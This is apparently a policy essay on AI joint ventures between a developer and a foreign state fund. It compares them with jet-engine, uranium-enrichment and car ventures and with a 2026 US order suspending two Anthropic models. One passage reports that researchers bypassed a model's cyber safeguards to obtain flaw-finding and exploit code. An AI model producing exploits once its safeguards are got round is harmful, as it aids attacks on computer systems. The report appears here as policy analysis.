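The home state is most likely to object to the recipes in line 4 and to line 5, which would apply even if the home state's own order caused the interruption. The developer should therefore get the home state to approve both lines before the fund pays for the building. The fund will probably dislike line 3, because its promise covers only models the developer chooses to sell.

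## What partners learned in earlier ventures: jet engines, uranium enrichment and cars

No AI venture has run long enough to show what fifty engineers would learn under such a licence, but older industries offer decades of evidence. General Electric (GE) kept the most secret part of a jet engine from its French partner. Three European governments shared uranium enrichment technology with one another and lost it to a subcontractor's employee. Chinese carmakers worked with foreign companies in joint factories for years, and economists have measured what they learned.

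### General Electric and the engine core

The core of a jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives a turbine with the hot gas. It is the hardest part to design and make, because its turbine blades spin very fast in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. In 1971 GE and Snecma, the French state-owned engine maker, agreed to develop an airliner engine together. GE would contribute the core, and Snecma its expertise in the fan, gearbox and low-pressure parts, according to FlightGlobal.

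GE had developed its engine core with public money for the American B-1 bomber, so it needed an export licence, which the US government refused in 1972. Treasury Secretary George Shultz objected that France would get the technology years before the bomber entered service, according to GE Aerospace's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*. The Defense Department feared that the core would end up with the Soviets.

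Early in 1973 GE proposed a compromise, which Flanigan put to President Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)*. The first core would go to France in late 1974, more than a year later than planned. GE would take charge of fitting the engine's parts together, and the most sensitive tests would take place in the United States. The Defense Department still preferred an all-American engine.

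Flanigan recommended a licence for reasons much like those that supporters of AI data centres abroad now give. The engine would cost about $350 million to develop, and neither GE nor its American rival Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to pay that alone. If they stayed out of Europe, the Europeans might form their own engine consortium. He accepted that the venture would make Snecma a stronger competitor in the long run.

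Nixon and the French president, Georges Pompidou, met in Iceland from 31 May to 1 June 1973. Nixon approved the licence on 4 June, on condition that France sign an agreement to protect the technology, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. France also had to agree not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. GE had offered the US government a royalty of $20,000 per engine and expected this to raise about $80 million, which implies sales of 4,000 engines. By 2009 the venture had delivered more than 20,000, according to GE Aerospace.

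The first complete engine, the CFM56, ran in Ohio in June 1974, and the two companies founded CFM International that September as equal owners. Histories of the venture usually say that the cores arrived in France sealed and that Snecma's engineers were forbidden to open them. Flanigan mentions the delay, GE's control of integration and the American tests, but no seal. Whatever the exact rule was, Snecma could do its half of the work without seeing inside the core, as long as it knew the dimensions, speeds, temperatures and pressures where its parts met GE's.

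Once airlines were flying the CFM56, nobody could keep its core closed, because maintenance shops have to open it to replace worn blades. Snecma also came to assemble complete engines, including GE's cores, at Villaroche near Paris. But GE has continued to design and make the core for both the CFM56 and its successor, the LEAP. The lasting restriction was on the knowledge needed to create a new core, and mechanics do not gain that knowledge by taking an old one apart.

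Snecma, which had mainly built military engines, learned to certify, mass-produce, sell and support engines for airliners. It developed its own cores largely through French military programmes. In 2004 it set up a venture with Russia's NPO Saturn to build an engine for a regional airliner, and this time Snecma supplied the core and Saturn the low-pressure parts. Snecma later developed its own business-jet engine, the Silvercrest, but had trouble with the compressor in the core. The aircraft maker Dassault gave up on the engine in 2017 and cancelled the jet it was meant to power. Experienced engine makers also have such failures, but Snecma still found a civil core difficult after co-owning the world's best-selling airliner engine for over forty years.

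A few years after the GE decision, the White House considered a less restrictive design for a venture between Pratt & Whitney and three European companies. The papers that accompany Scowcroft and Seidman (1976), in *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement*, describe terms that would let the partners develop and produce the engine core together, using technology up to a set level. The companies would need further American approval to use newer technology in later versions. A home state could license AI methods one generation at a time in the same way, but its officials would have to recognise when a training recipe belonged to a new generation, which is harder than identifying a new turbine.

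### Urenco's two kinds of decision

About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3% to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Because the same machines can enrich uranium for either purpose, governments guard the designs closely.

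Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany each developed centrifuges for enriching uranium in the 1960s. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo and agreed to combine their work. Their company, Urenco, finds customers, sets prices and runs the plants. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises secrecy, inspections and any transfer of the technology to another country. Its decisions must be unanimous, and each government has one vote, unlike at Intelsat, where members' votes depended on their use of its satellites.

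This division would suit an AI venture with a state. The directors could decide what to charge a hospital, while a committee of the home and host states decided whether weights could move to a new site or whether the developer could teach a new method. Each government would keep its veto without having to interfere in ordinary business. But all three Urenco governments brought centrifuges of their own, while in the example venture one side brings nearly all the technology. A veto over transfers would therefore be worth much less to the host state than a right to receive technology.

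### What A. Q. Khan took

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo helping to translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied parts and materials. A Dutch ministerial inquiry reconstructed his work at Almelo in 1979.

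Pakistan enriched its first small amount of uranium in 1978 and could make weapons-grade material by the early 1980s. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

The Joint Committee's veto could not prevent this, because Khan did not ask any government for a transfer. FDO gave him the documents to translate. An AI venture has people in similar positions, such as contractors who prepare training data or repair the software that links the chips. The example licence's schedule of permitted systems and rooms would need to cover the contractors' staff as well as the fund's fifty engineers.

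Pakistan had the designs but still needed years of work to use them. It had to buy special steel, bearings and electronics, often from Urenco's suppliers, and then build thousands of machines that could spin for long periods without breaking. Those purchases gave Western governments a chance to stop the programme, but they reacted too slowly. Export controls on AI chips give them a similar chance today. In the example venture, however, a 500-megawatt site full of chips is already in the host state, so an engineer who left with a training recipe would be near the equipment needed to use it.

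### Machines without the technology

Urenco's owners later found a way to supply centrifuges to other countries without teaching them to build the machines. The French company Areva needed to replace an old enrichment plant that used far more electricity than a centrifuge plant does. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, which France signed with the three Urenco governments in 2005, Areva bought half of Enrichment Technology Company, the Urenco subsidiary that develops and makes the centrifuges. Areva received a share of the profits and sealed centrifuges for its replacement plant in southern France, but the plant's operators do not get the designs.

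The United States, which has had nuclear weapons since 1945, accepted similar terms. A 1992 treaty with the three governments allowed Urenco's technology into an American plant. In 2010 Urenco opened a plant in New Mexico, which it owns and equips with machines from Europe.

Sealing works better for centrifuges than it did for jet engines because a centrifuge runs for many years without repairs, so the operator has no reason to look inside. A partner can also use an AI model over a network without looking inside it. But the partner has a reason to look if it wants to find out why the model performs badly in the local language, or to change the model deeply. The adapter described in the previous section removes that need for many jobs, but it also limits what the partner can learn.

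A recipient of sealed technology also depends on the supplier's conditions. The American government considers Urenco's uranium unusable for its military needs because the technology comes with a promise of peaceful use, so it has kept funding an American-designed centrifuge. A host state that received only a sealed model might likewise use that model in its hospitals and pay for its own model for its army.

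### What Chinese carmakers learned from their partners

China's first car ventures, in the 1980s, taught Chinese companies little because the ventures mostly assembled imported kits. In 1994 the government banned kit assembly, required research centres and local parts, and limited foreign ownership to 50%, so a foreign carmaker that wanted to produce in China had to share a factory with a Chinese company. The ownership limit lasted until 2022.

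*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025) examines what the Chinese partners gained, using surveys of Chinese car owners by the market research company J.D. Power from 2001 to 2014. The basic figures, in defects per 100 new cars, look very good for the partners.

| Who made the car | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
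|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese companies with a foreign partner, under their own brands | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese companies without one | 348 | 133 |

Chinese carmakers with a foreign partner began well behind the others and finished slightly ahead. This alone does not show that they learned from the ventures, because they were all state-owned and the government may have helped them in other ways.

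Bai and colleagues therefore looked at what each car was good at. BMW's venture with the Chinese company Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW, also Chinese, makes cars that use little fuel. If Brilliance's own cars also stand out for their engines and FAW's for their fuel economy, the Chinese companies have probably learned from the ventures, because a general subsidy would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

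They compared cars on 19 measures, such as engine, seats and transmission. For each model they first removed its overall quality that year and whatever was typical of its class, which left only its relative strengths. Then they estimated how closely a Chinese model followed a venture's model:

*relative strength of the Chinese model = a + b × relative strength of the venture's model*

Cars made by a venture and by its own partner resembled each other more than other pairs of cars in the same class did. Where the venture's car was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) better on some point, the partner's car was better on it by an extra 0.098 standard deviations. The figure for two cars made by the same venture was 0.584, so the partner picked up about 17% of the resemblance found inside one company.

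To express this in defects, Bai and colleagues compared the partners' 498 defects per 100 cars in 2001 with the ventures' average of 179 over the whole period. The gap is 319, and 9.8% of it is 31. The partners had cut defects by 375 per 100 cars by 2014, so learning through ownership accounts for 31/375, or 8.3%, of the improvement. The calculation assumes that the result for relative strengths also applies to overall quality.

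The 8.3% figure, small for a policy that caused so much anger in Washington, measures only the extra benefit of being a partner. It excludes anything that all Chinese carmakers may have learned from the arrival of Volkswagen and Toyota, as well as production savings that did not change quality. Bai and colleagues do not estimate what would have happened without the policy, but they point out that foreign companies might have brought better technology if they could have owned their factories outright.

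### How the knowledge moved

The best clue to how partners learned comes from workers changing jobs. Bai and colleagues used LinkedIn to collect the careers of 52,898 people in the Chinese car industry. Of those who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27.2% went to the venture's own partner, compared with 9.3% expected if they had moved at random. This extra movement accounts for about 34% of the learning. Shared suppliers account for another 14%. A venture's car and its partner's had 12 suppliers in common on average, compared with 5.4 for other pairs. Neither estimate proves cause and effect, and LinkedIn covers only some workers.

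Formal transfers hardly mattered, since only 27 of the 10,626 patent sales and licences involving car companies came from a joint venture. The partners' cars came to resemble the ventures' cars more as the ventures produced more, while the partners' own production experience had no effect on the resemblance. This suggests that the partners learned mainly by watching. The resemblance was clearest after more than ten years of partnership.

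Nearly three in four of the people who left the ventures for a Chinese carmaker went to companies that had no stake in the venture they left. A home state that approves a partner therefore also has to consider that partner's competitors. The fund in the example venture, meanwhile, risks paying for training that benefits other local companies.

*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) covers all of Chinese manufacturing. It follows companies from 1998 to 2007 and compares those that became partners in a joint venture with those that never did. Foreign investors tended to choose companies that were already large, productive and inventive, which could make the ventures look better than they were. But the chosen companies had not been pulling ahead of the others before the ventures began.

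After a company became a partner, its productivity (what it produced from given labour and capital) was 7.3% higher on average, and it applied for about 5% more patents. The estimated productivity gain was 15% under a statistical method that allows for ventures starting in different years. Gains were largest when the foreign investor was British or American. Small, young and private partners gained more than large, old and state-owned ones. This is discouraging for a state fund that plans to send engineers from a national champion.

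Other companies in the same industry also gained. When joint ventures' share of an industry's sales rose by one percentage point, the productivity of other Chinese companies was about 0.9% higher. The figure was about 1.5% after China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001. In an earlier version of the work, the ventures themselves were about 30% more productive than other Chinese companies, and their Chinese parents gained less. Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *China’s Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology*, think this fits with foreign investors willingly teaching the venture while trying to keep their knowledge from its Chinese parent.

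Howell (2018), in *Joint ventures and technology adoption*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about cars. When China introduced fuel economy standards, carmakers had to adopt better technology or sell worse cars. Companies with joint ventures cut quality and price relative to companies without them. She argues that a company earning good profits from a joint venture has little incentive to develop a car that would compete with the venture's own.

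The findings are compatible, because a partner can learn its teacher's strengths and still invest too little in its own products. A fund that earned 49% of the profits from a popular foreign model would have the same reason not to finance a local rival. That would reassure the foreign developer, but a host state that wanted a domestic developer would have to put the engineers in a company that did not depend on the venture's dividends.

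### The race to learn

Management researchers had described such partnerships as races to learn long before these studies. Gary Hamel studied nine international alliances for *Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning Within International Strategic Alliances* (1991). He concluded that a company learns from its partner if it intends to, if it can see the partner's work, and if its staff can absorb what they see. The faster learner comes to need its partner less and gains bargaining power. An alliance that ends early may therefore have succeeded for one side.

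In *Knowledge, Bargaining Power, and the Instability of International Joint Ventures* (1997), Andrew Inkpen and Paul Beamish argue that a foreign company often takes a local partner because it doesn't know the market, the officials or the workforce, and may want to buy the partner out after a few years, once it does. In China, joint ventures in which both sides held shares fell from 43% of foreign direct investment in 1997 to 21% in 2007, while wholly foreign-owned companies rose from 36% to 77%. This doesn't prove their theory, because the law also became more permissive in those years. Foreign companies probably also found that full ownership protected their know-how better, according to NBER's *The Spillover Effects of International Joint Ventures in China*.

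An AI developer would learn a host state's permit system quickly, but it would still need a power station. The fund's control of electricity therefore gives it an advantage for as long as electricity is scarce. The balance could shift further toward the fund if its engineers learned to train a competitive model, because it would then have the skill as well as the electricity and half the site.

The example of CFM International suggests that partners do not have to race to learn each other's technology. GE and Snecma agreed in 2008 to extend their equal partnership to 2040. Each made a part of the engine that the other had stopped trying to make for that engine, and each had half of a very profitable business. If Snecma had received the design of the engine's core in 1974, it would probably have had less reason to stay.

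### Which precedent fits which asset

People often compare model weights to an engine core because both are the expensive centre of the product. An engine core is hard to copy, even for someone who owns one. China bought CFM56 engines in the early 1980s, and according to widely repeated but unconfirmed reports, its engineers used the core as a starting point for the WS-10, a fighter engine. If the reports are true, they still needed about three decades to make the WS-10 reliable.

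Model weights are easy to copy, which is also a weakness of design documents. But like a finished machine, they are opaque, and a partner cannot tell from them which data the developer chose, what it tried first or why earlier training runs failed.

| What the developer brings | How easily the partner can copy it | What the partner learns from it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on machines at the site | In minutes, if security fails | Little about training a successor | Urenco's sealed centrifuges, with a weaker seal |
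| Training methods | In minutes from a document, or from memory | How to train new models | The designs that Khan took |
| Skill in running and adapting models | Only through practice | How to do the same for other suppliers' models | Chinese car ventures |
| Future models | Not before they exist | Nothing until delivery | GE's continuing work on new cores |

The centrifuge comparison makes AI security look stronger than it is in one respect. Breaking open a sealed centrifuge still leaves the long task of manufacturing more, whereas anyone who gets past the protection on one machine holding the weights can copy them to as many machines as they have chips for.

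Khan's case is a better guide than the car studies to how AI training methods could spread. Carmakers needed ten years because much of what they learned consisted of routines, such as how to fit a door or test a supplier's parts. Some AI know-how is similar, especially the judgement needed to rescue a failing training run, but one person can take the methods that are quickest to explain, as Khan took the centrifuge designs. A developer could let the fund's engineers work beside its own for years on running and adapting models, as in the car factories, and still restrict its newest training methods as strictly as Urenco should have restricted its designs.

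If AI operating skills spread as slowly as skills did in the car factories, a venture that ended in its sixth year would close before the fund's engineers had learned most of what they came to learn. They would probably learn faster than the car engineers did, because they could practise on public models in the evenings, which a Chinese car engineer could not do with a BMW production line. The fund should test this early, for instance by asking its engineers to adapt and run a public model without the developer's help in the second year.

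A division of labour like CFM's would give the fund more than training for its engineers. The developer would make the model, as GE makes the engine core. The fund would design its own share of the finished service, such as speech recognition for local dialects, the tests for medical use and the software that connects the model to government records. Both would agree in advance on how the parts exchange data. The fund's engineers would then be responsible for something that customers pay for, and they could become good at it without seeing how the developer trains a model.

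## Do governments keep their side of the bargain?

Even if the fund's engineers do this work well, they could lose the model it depends on, because a government can override a contract between companies. The home state can forbid the developer to deliver, and the host state can take over the site. The people who break a government's promise are often not the ones who made it, and sometimes they don't know about it.

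### Britain's share of the atomic bomb

In the summer of 1941, British scientists knew more than the Americans about how to build an atomic bomb. When President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October, the British government hesitated. By early 1943 the American project was far larger, and its managers had stopped sharing most information with Britain. Prime Minister Winston Churchill pressed Roosevelt until the president reversed that policy.

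Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. They agreed that neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb against the other, and that each needed the other's consent before using it on anyone else or passing information to a third country. Scientists working on the same research would share their results fully, but a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would approve any exchange about building and running the large plants. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war.

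In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill went further, agreeing in a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and officials in Washington had to ask London for a copy of the memorandum. The American copy had ended up among his naval aide's papers, apparently because someone thought "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the atomic bomb project, had to do with ships.

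Congress had not approved either document, and most of its members did not know they existed. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946, ended the exchange and made the worst violations punishable by death. Lawmakers had reason to worry, since the British physicist Alan Nunn May had recently confessed to passing secrets from the wartime project to the Soviet Union. But Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

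British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained before the Act. About two dozen of them had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Britain's first bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. But the Americans had kept the British away from Hanford, where reactors made the plutonium, so Britain had to develop its own reactors and chemical plant. What its scientists had learned in a joint laboratory in Canada helped. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, six years after the Act.

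Britain also had a claim to half the uranium ore that it bought jointly with the United States, mostly from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it let the United States have all the Congolese ore for two years and gave up its veto over the use of the bomb. In return it got information on nine limited subjects, which helped little with weapons.

Cooperation resumed in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite and Britain tested hydrogen bombs. Congress amended the Act to allow exchanges with allies that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and it is still in force. Britain received American weapon designs and a submarine reactor, but only after it showed that it could build a bomb without American help.

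### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

France set up the uranium enrichment company Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden in 1973. Its plant in southern France was the one Areva later replaced with sealed centrifuges. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its 10% share indirectly, by owning 40% of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif. Iran also lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant and gained the right to buy a tenth of its output.

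After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for the loan back. Eurodif demanded damages for the cancelled orders, and a Paris court froze the loan repayments as security for that claim. Iran received none of the enriched uranium, though it had no finished power reactor to put it in. When Iran revived its nuclear programme around 1990 and asked for fuel, by most accounts France replied that the supply contract had expired.

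The parties fought for years before arbitrators and in the French courts. France made a first payment of $330 million in November 1986, and the governments reached a final settlement at the end of 1991. France repaid about $1.6 billion in all, including interest, and Iran kept its indirect shares. During the dispute, bombs went off in Paris and militants in Lebanon kidnapped French citizens. It is still disputed how far the payments resulted from this pressure rather than from the legal case.

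Each side could claim that the other had broken the bargain first. Iran's 10% share in Eurodif had brought it money after twelve years but no fuel, and Iranian officials later cited the venture as a reason to enrich uranium in Iran.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

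Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave no details of its security concern. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but left its older models on.

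A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it, triggered the export controls. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

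Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company ran the tests itself, but the government has published no evidence against the results. Anthropic still trained a new filter with the government's help. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

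On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In his letter to the company, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

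The order's legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or code, so the developer has probably not exported any technology. Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the order had achieved its purpose before a court was likely to rule on it.

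Allies objected even though Americans had lost access too. A spokesman for the European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) quotes President Emmanuel Macron warning that France would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The same alarm prompted Austria's invitation to Anthropic.

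IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* gives a calmer account, describing the order as a disputed safety measure that affected foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Leicht agrees that hurting allies was not the goal, but thinks officials never seriously considered the effect on them. If so, partner states have more reason to worry, because they cannot bargain over a decision made without any thought of them.

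### The example venture under the same order

The rule Commerce used counts a company as foreign if it is not incorporated in the United States. The example venture is a host-state company, so it would have counted as foreign despite the developer's 51% stake. The order would have covered the venture, the fund's fifty engineers and nearly every customer. It would also have covered any of the developer's staff at the site who were neither American citizens nor permanent residents.

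Keeping the weights at the site would have made the venture's legal position worse. The Harvard Law Review argument covers people who only exchange questions and answers with a model, but access to the weights themselves probably counts as a release of technology. Rozenshtein also thinks weights are the best fit for export control, and notes that such a control could exclude the foreign researchers a developer needs to fix the fault.

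Identity checks would have made the outcome worse for the partner. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so the order cut off American companies too, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. A developer that could tell them apart would have kept serving Americans, so the ban on foreigners would have harmed Washington much less and could have lasted longer. The checks that the American and Emirati governments promised for the Abu Dhabi campus would make it easier to tell users apart.

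The developer would not have broken the example licence, which promises new models only "if the home state allows it". The trustee would not have released its stored model either, because hospitals could have kept using an older one. If the venture paid $365 million a year for the newest model, a refund for 18 days would be $18 million. That would be fair to the fund, but it would not help a security team that had lost its best tool during an attack. The venture would also have had to find every program that automatically switched to the latest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stresses this risk for companies with foreign staff.

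G42 at least knows that its chip approval expires in April 2027. The June order gave nobody time to prepare.

### Six remedies, tried on the three cases

| Remedy | Atomic exchange, 1946 | Eurodif, 1979 | Anthropic's models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that the legislature has approved | Probably, since Congress would have known what it was breaking | Little, since Iran wanted to leave | Only if it covered AI models and had a narrow security exception |
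| Arbitration | No, neither state had agreed to it | Partly: it kept the claims alive, but brought no fuel | No, the US government had signed no contract with customers |
| Investment treaty | No, Britain had lost information, not property | Perhaps, for the frozen loan | Unlikely, for 18 days without two models |
| Political-risk insurance | No, money could not replace the knowledge | No, Iran had cancelled its own orders | Probably not, the interruption was too short |
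| Assets held as security | A little: Britain traded its ore for some information | Yes for France, which held the loan | It would have compensated customers, but probably not stopped the order |
| Mutual dependence | Yes, but only after twelve years | No, France could run the plant without Iran | Not for allies, who had no time to use what they had |

A treaty binds the state, including later governments, but in American law Congress can override it with a newer statute. American courts then apply the statute, even though the country is in breach of the treaty. Approval by Congress therefore makes a breach more embarrassing but does not rule it out. The 1958 agreement has lasted partly because Congress changed the law first. Merchant's proposed exemption for Australia would also need Congress's support, or the next Commerce Secretary could withdraw it.

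Arbitration takes a dispute away from either side's courts. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce arbitrators' decisions made abroad. Collecting the money from a state is still difficult. Courts generally will not seize another state's embassies, warships or central-bank reserves, though they may take property that it uses for business. In the Eurodif case in 1984, France's highest court held that a creditor could seize a state's asset if the state had assigned it to the commercial activity behind the claim, a test that Iran's loan could meet.

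In the example venture, the host state's fund is legally separate from the state. If the police seize the site, the developer may win an arbitration award against the state and still be unable to claim the fund's 49% stake. The state should therefore sign the arbitration clause itself and waive its immunity over named assets. The home state will almost certainly refuse to sign anything similar, so arbitration protects the developer from the host state much better than it protects the host state from the US government.

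Investment treaties favour the same side. They let a foreign investor bring a claim directly against a state that takes its property without compensation, so a developer could use one if the host seized its data centre. But the United States has long had no such treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so an American developer would need to invest through a subsidiary in a country that has one with the host, and do so before any dispute starts. The fund could use such a treaty only to protect assets it owned in the home state. Recent American treaties also let each government decide for itself which measures its security requires.

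Political-risk insurance pays an investor after a seizure or a war, and sometimes after the loss of an export licence. Insurers often wait about six months before treating an interruption as permanent. The developer would probably need many insurers to cover its $7.65 billion share of the site, and a payout would not recover model weights that had been copied.

Security works differently because it raises the cost of a breach in advance. Suppose the state's fund placed $8 billion of shares with a custodian in a third country and would forfeit them if its government seized the site. By seizing it, the state would gain the developer's $7.65 billion share but lose $8 billion. The developer could also deposit money, which the fund would collect if deliveries stopped. But if the developer's home state ordered the stop, the developer would be paying for its government's decision. At most, the deposit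 would give the developer a strong reason to fight the order. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Microsoft has promised European customers it would fight such orders in court.

Mutual dependence is the only remedy that doesn't need a judge to enforce it. Britain obtained a little nuclear cooperation from the United States in 1948 because of its uranium ore, and far more in 1958 because it had built its own bombs. Leicht doubts that economic interest binds the present American administration. The June order partly supports him, because officials imposed it even though a long ban would damage America's AI industry. But they ended it within three weeks, so dependence seems better at shortening an interruption than at preventing one.

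### Leaving room for a real emergency

Promising a partner uninterrupted service whatever happened would be dangerous. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If its safeguards failed badly, a government would have to act within hours, before anyone could prove the case to an arbitrator. The host state would want the same power to act quickly if a model at the site began to damage its hospitals. Anthropic accepted in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

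A clause that excuses the developer whenever its government objects leaves the partner with nothing to rely on, because it treats a dangerous fault, a trade dispute and a grudge against the company's chief executive alike. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, suggests how to tell these apart. The four members asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the fault, and what would end the ban.

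The home and host states could agree on a timetable for suspensions. Either government could suspend a model immediately for three days without giving reasons. To extend the suspension, it would have to show its evidence to technical experts whom both sides had approved, and state what repair would satisfy it. After 14 days, it would have to renew the suspension in writing. Customers in both countries would face the same limits and regain access at the same time. The developer would keep an older model running throughout.

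In the June case, these rules would have required the government to produce the Amazon report by 15 June and allowed experts to check Anthropic's claim about weaker models. Returning Mythos 5 to American organisations first, on 26 June, would have been a breach. The rules would force a government acting on a pretext to defend it early, with little disadvantage to one facing a real emergency.

The contract between the developer and the fund would settle only who bears the cost of a suspension. Spencer Fane recommends remedies that grow with the suspension's length, starting with notice and lower fees, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to end the contract. For the example venture, a refund could start on the first day, and the fund could have a right to leave after 90 days. The developer would probably accept a refund more readily than a penalty, since it cannot control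 its government.

If governments still refuse to show secret evidence to foreigners, a trusted testing body could examine it on the foreigners' behalf. A minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But that access depended on goodwill. Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of its tests of the next version, Mythos 5.1 (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). A venture that relied on such a body would have to give it a contractual right to test every new model.

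## Can a venture be dissolved without leaving its technology behind?

Most joint ventures eventually end, even without government interference. When this one does, the developer and the fund will have to divide a company, a site full of chips and a model that either side could secretly keep. Studies of older ventures show roughly when the split is likely to happen and who ends up with the business.

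### How long ventures last

*The Instability of Joint Ventures* (Mata and Portugal, 2010) tracks 2,234 ventures between Portuguese and foreign owners that began between 1983 and 1999. It counts a venture as over when it closed or when one side held more than 90% of it.

| Years after the start | Still joint ventures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 13 | 8% |

The Portuguese data cover companies of every size, and a typical venture had only about 14 employees. Larger ventures seem to last longer. In *Joint Venture Exits* (2022), Ankura, a consultancy that advises on such deals, gives a median life of ten years. Ankura (2021) found that 31% of large ventures ended within five years, compared with 66% of all ventures in the Portuguese data.

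Ankura describes the ten-year median as largely unchanged for decades, but Ankura (2020) found that ventures formed in the late 1980s lasted about 15 years and those formed from 2005 to 2009 only six. Part of this drop may not be real, because if Ankura averaged only ventures that had already ended, it left out the longest-lived ventures in the later group.

Usually one partner buys the other out. *All Joint Ventures Come to an End* (Pyle, 2022) reports that two thirds end this way, while the rest close, are sold to an outside buyer or list on a stock exchange. The figure excludes ventures with a purely financial investor, so it fits a state fund that wants knowledge better than one that only wants a return. *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes* (Hennart, Kim and Zeng, 1998) found that, among 355 Japanese holdings in American manufacturers, owners gave up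 shares in joint ventures sooner than companies they owned outright. The difference came from sales, not factory closures. These figures don't show how many sales followed a quarrel.

How soon a joint venture ends depends on which partner leaves. *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*, by Konara, Stone and Mohr, traced 459 ventures in China. By the end of 2014, the foreign partner had sold its share in 62 of them and bought out the local partner in 48. More than half of the sales came within four years, while half of the buyouts took more than seven.

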